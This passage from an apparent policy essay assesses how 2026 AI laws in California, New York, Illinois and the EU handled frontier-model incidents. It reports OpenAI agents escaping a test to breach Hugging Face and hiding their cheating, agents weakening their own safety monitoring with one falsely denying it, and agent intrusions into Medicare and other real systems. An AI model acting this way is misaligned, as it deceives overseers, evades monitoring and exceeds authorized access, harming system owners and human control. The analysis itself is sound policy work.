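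Competition law raises a different difficulty, because rivals that agree to slow down are agreeing to limit what they sell, which is what cartels do. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. Congress could let them share information about dangers and safeguards for a fixed period, with officials present, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. But they can't plan a slowdown without discussing when they will release their models, which is also commercially sensitive. Competition would be safer if a public authority set the pace by law, because the companies would then have nothing to agree among themselves. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants industry-wide safety norms but warns against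 entrenching the companies that set them. Ramzanali and Lenhart would give a new federal agency the job of promoting both competition and safety.

Governments could also pay for computing and share it with universities and small companies. California's SB 53 included a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Even 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's range, would cost more than $300 million and might be out of date within a few years. A cluster that size would support a lot of academic research and could help train independent evaluators, who are in short supply. It would not create a new competitor at the frontier unless the state spent billions, and adding a competitor would work against any effort to slow the race.

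## What AI rules in force have done so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, except for CalCompute, which depends on money from a later budget, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The European Union's AI Act also binds the leading developers, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. The European rules may have brought information to officials sooner, but there is hardly any evidence yet that the Californian or European law has made AI safer. Most of the known accidents of 2026 seem to fall outside California's reporting rules.

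### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must summarise the risks it found and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law bars retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers.

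SB 53 sets no safety standard and leaves the developer to decide which risks are too high and which precautions are enough. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Before passing the bill, the Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, made the internal assessments confidential, and dropped yearly outside audits, which would have started in 2030 under amendments from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

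New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed even more. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor negotiated amendments and signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the ban and mostly follows California's law.

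New York added a supervisory office within its financial regulator, which large developers will pay for. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The system is closer to a register than to licensing, because the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

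Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits and the duty to publish a framework don't start until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

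An engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would have auditors check whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, but they would not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon begin approving and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks.

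Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine reasonably calls the laws a national standard in practice.

But their shared threshold may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If his figures count every stage of training, as the state laws do, the duties to summarise a model's risks and report its accidents would not apply to those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

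### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish violations. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, count as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must also assess and reduce dangers such as biological attacks, hacking and loss of human control, and report serious incidents.

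The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a company and can test a model if the documents are not enough, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that the Commission has added 38 people to the office and set up a channel for whistleblowers.

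| Law | Compute threshold for the main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
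| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Without undue delay | Outside testing of the most capable models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A Californian fine would embarrass such a company but barely affect its profits.

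The AI Office first used its powers on 29 August 2026. It sent questions about safety to some leading developers, and asked more than 30 other companies why they had not published summaries of their training data. Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Still, the duties had applied for a year without penalties, and that had evidently not been enough to get many companies to publish.

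### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effects of AI laws on frontier developers are harder to measure than the effects of European privacy law on websites, because researchers had thousands of websites to study. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and nearly all sell in both California and Europe, so there is no similar group of unregulated developers to compare them with. The companies also respond to customers, lawsuits, the press and the White House, so a new precaution may have nothing to do with a new law.

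A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that AI rules work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4% without rules and 2% with them. The chance of a quiet year is then 96% without rules and 98% with them. It would take about 34 quiet years in a row before the record was twice as likely with the rules as without them.

Published safety frameworks are little evidence of SB 53's effect because, according to the law's own findings, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The law made publication compulsory and the promises in the frameworks enforceable. Enforceability could matter a good deal if a company wanted to abandon a precaution quietly, but nobody can yet say how often it has made a difference.

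Frameworks and risk reports are also only as informative as the company makes them. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

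METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so an attorney general would want to see findings like these. They don't prove a violation, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But officials learned of the problem from an outside group that Anthropic had invited, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to invite one.

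Reporting times may eventually be a better measure. New York's 72-hour deadline will apply to many of the same companies that have had 15 days in California, so officials could see whether reports arrive faster. Outsiders will find this harder to check because the reports are confidential. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028, and Illinois would do so from 2029 under its engrossed bill. But a rise in the totals could mean either that there were more accidents or that companies were reporting them more honestly.

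### What counts as an incident

The accidents of 2026 are a more immediate test, and the result depends heavily on how a law defines an incident. SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
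- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The last category requires no actual harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. New York's law and the engrossed Illinois bill set shorter deadlines but use the same four categories, so they don't expand what developers have to report.

### OpenAI's agents

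The Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries and too little damage to fall under SB 53's first three categories, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as deception. The agents did try to hide their cheating, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability rather than dishonesty. But a lawyer could argue that hiding cheating from a test's graders doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

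The AI Act probably did more. A Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is the best sign so far that a rule has sped up disclosure to a government, but it is ambiguous because the companies might have disclosed the incidents anyway, and the Commission could not yet fine them at the time.

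No rule in force would clearly have prevented the breach. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software. Running hacking tests on computers with no physical route to the internet might have stopped them, but none of the four laws specifically requires this. The AI Act's general duty to reduce risk could cover such a precaution if it applies to testing.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, it described two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

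That denial fits California's definition of deception better than anything else on the public record. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour but thought it might be harmless over-persistence. If so, the case may not have shown a higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would then not have had to report it. Developers make that judgement first about their own models, and any reports they file are exempt from California's public records law.

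### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

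SB 53 would probably not have shortened the delay. The breach had minor effects and no reported injuries, so it was unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. Even if it had counted, OpenAI would have reported it to California, whose officials may pass reports to the federal government and state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments. A report under the AI Act would have gone to Brussels. A duty to warn the owner of a breached system within 72 hours would have been much more useful to Australia, but none of the four laws includes one.

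Reporting deadlines also start only when a company notices or reasonably suspects that something has gone wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Rules on monitoring may therefore speed up disclosure more than shortening the deadline further would.

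### Anthropic's four intrusions

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the first three cases the error was at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Claude used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

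These cases don't seem to meet any part of California's definition, since they involved no known injuries and no concealment. They were also the easiest to prevent, because someone only had to check the network connection before the test began. An Illinois auditor might have caught the error if Anthropic's framework had required that check and the auditor had also looked at the company's contractors, but those audits are more than a year away.

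Anthropic's first disclosure came days after OpenAI's, so a rival's example may have mattered as much as any law.

### Brussels and the research exemption

By mid-October the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary explanations inadequate and had sent formal requests, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. On 6 November it asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The answers arrived on 24 November.

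On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company by then.

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's accidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

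The text supports both readings. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside one. The exclusion would be harder to claim for any model already on sale when the company tested it.

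If the lawyers win, the Act will not cover the stage at which many of the worst accidents of 2026 happened. If the Commission wins, it will be able to punish an escape but perhaps not order precautions beforehand. The threat of a large fine would still give developers a reason to take those precautions, which makes this the most important test of the Act so far. A fine would also anger Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

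### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept that model and Mythos 5 off the market until informal negotiations ended the restriction. The government cited national security, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. This was the strongest action any government took against a frontier model that year, and it was not taken under any of these laws.

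The controls show that the American government can take a released model off the market within days, which SB 53 doesn't allow California to do. Whether the suspension made anyone safer is unclear. If the models' safeguards had a serious weakness that Anthropic repaired in those weeks, it could have prevented harm, but the public has no test results from before and after the suspension to judge this by. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

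Export controls also regulate access to a product, so they do little about accidents inside a company. A government worried about another breach like Hugging Face's would need to know how the developer isolates its tests, and cutting off customers doesn't provide that information.

### Voluntary restraint

Companies also limited themselves in 2026, though not always consistently. Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, but it dropped those commitments in February. The Center for AI Safety later cited that decision when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

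SB 53 was already in force and allowed the change, because it holds a company to a promise only while the promise stays in its framework. The law may even encourage lawyers to advise companies to promise less, since it penalizes breaking a published commitment but not declining to make one. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change for this reason.

Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, by more than six weeks for its next system, Mynavi News reported. No law required this delay or OpenAI's pause in September. A six-week delay is useful if safety researchers have specific work to finish, but it is small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. If progress were twice as fast as before, a year with a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the earlier pace.

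Amodei argues that one company's restraint spreads to others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the accord that six executives signed at the White House in September recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

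The evidence that these practices spread comes mostly from Amodei, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. He admits that the mechanism works best when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. He also considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

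Voluntary measures have gone further than the American laws. SB 53 does not require a developer to delay training, let evaluators work in its offices or open its internal data to METR. Because these arrangements are voluntary, Anthropic can end any of them at any time, as it did with its commitment to pause.
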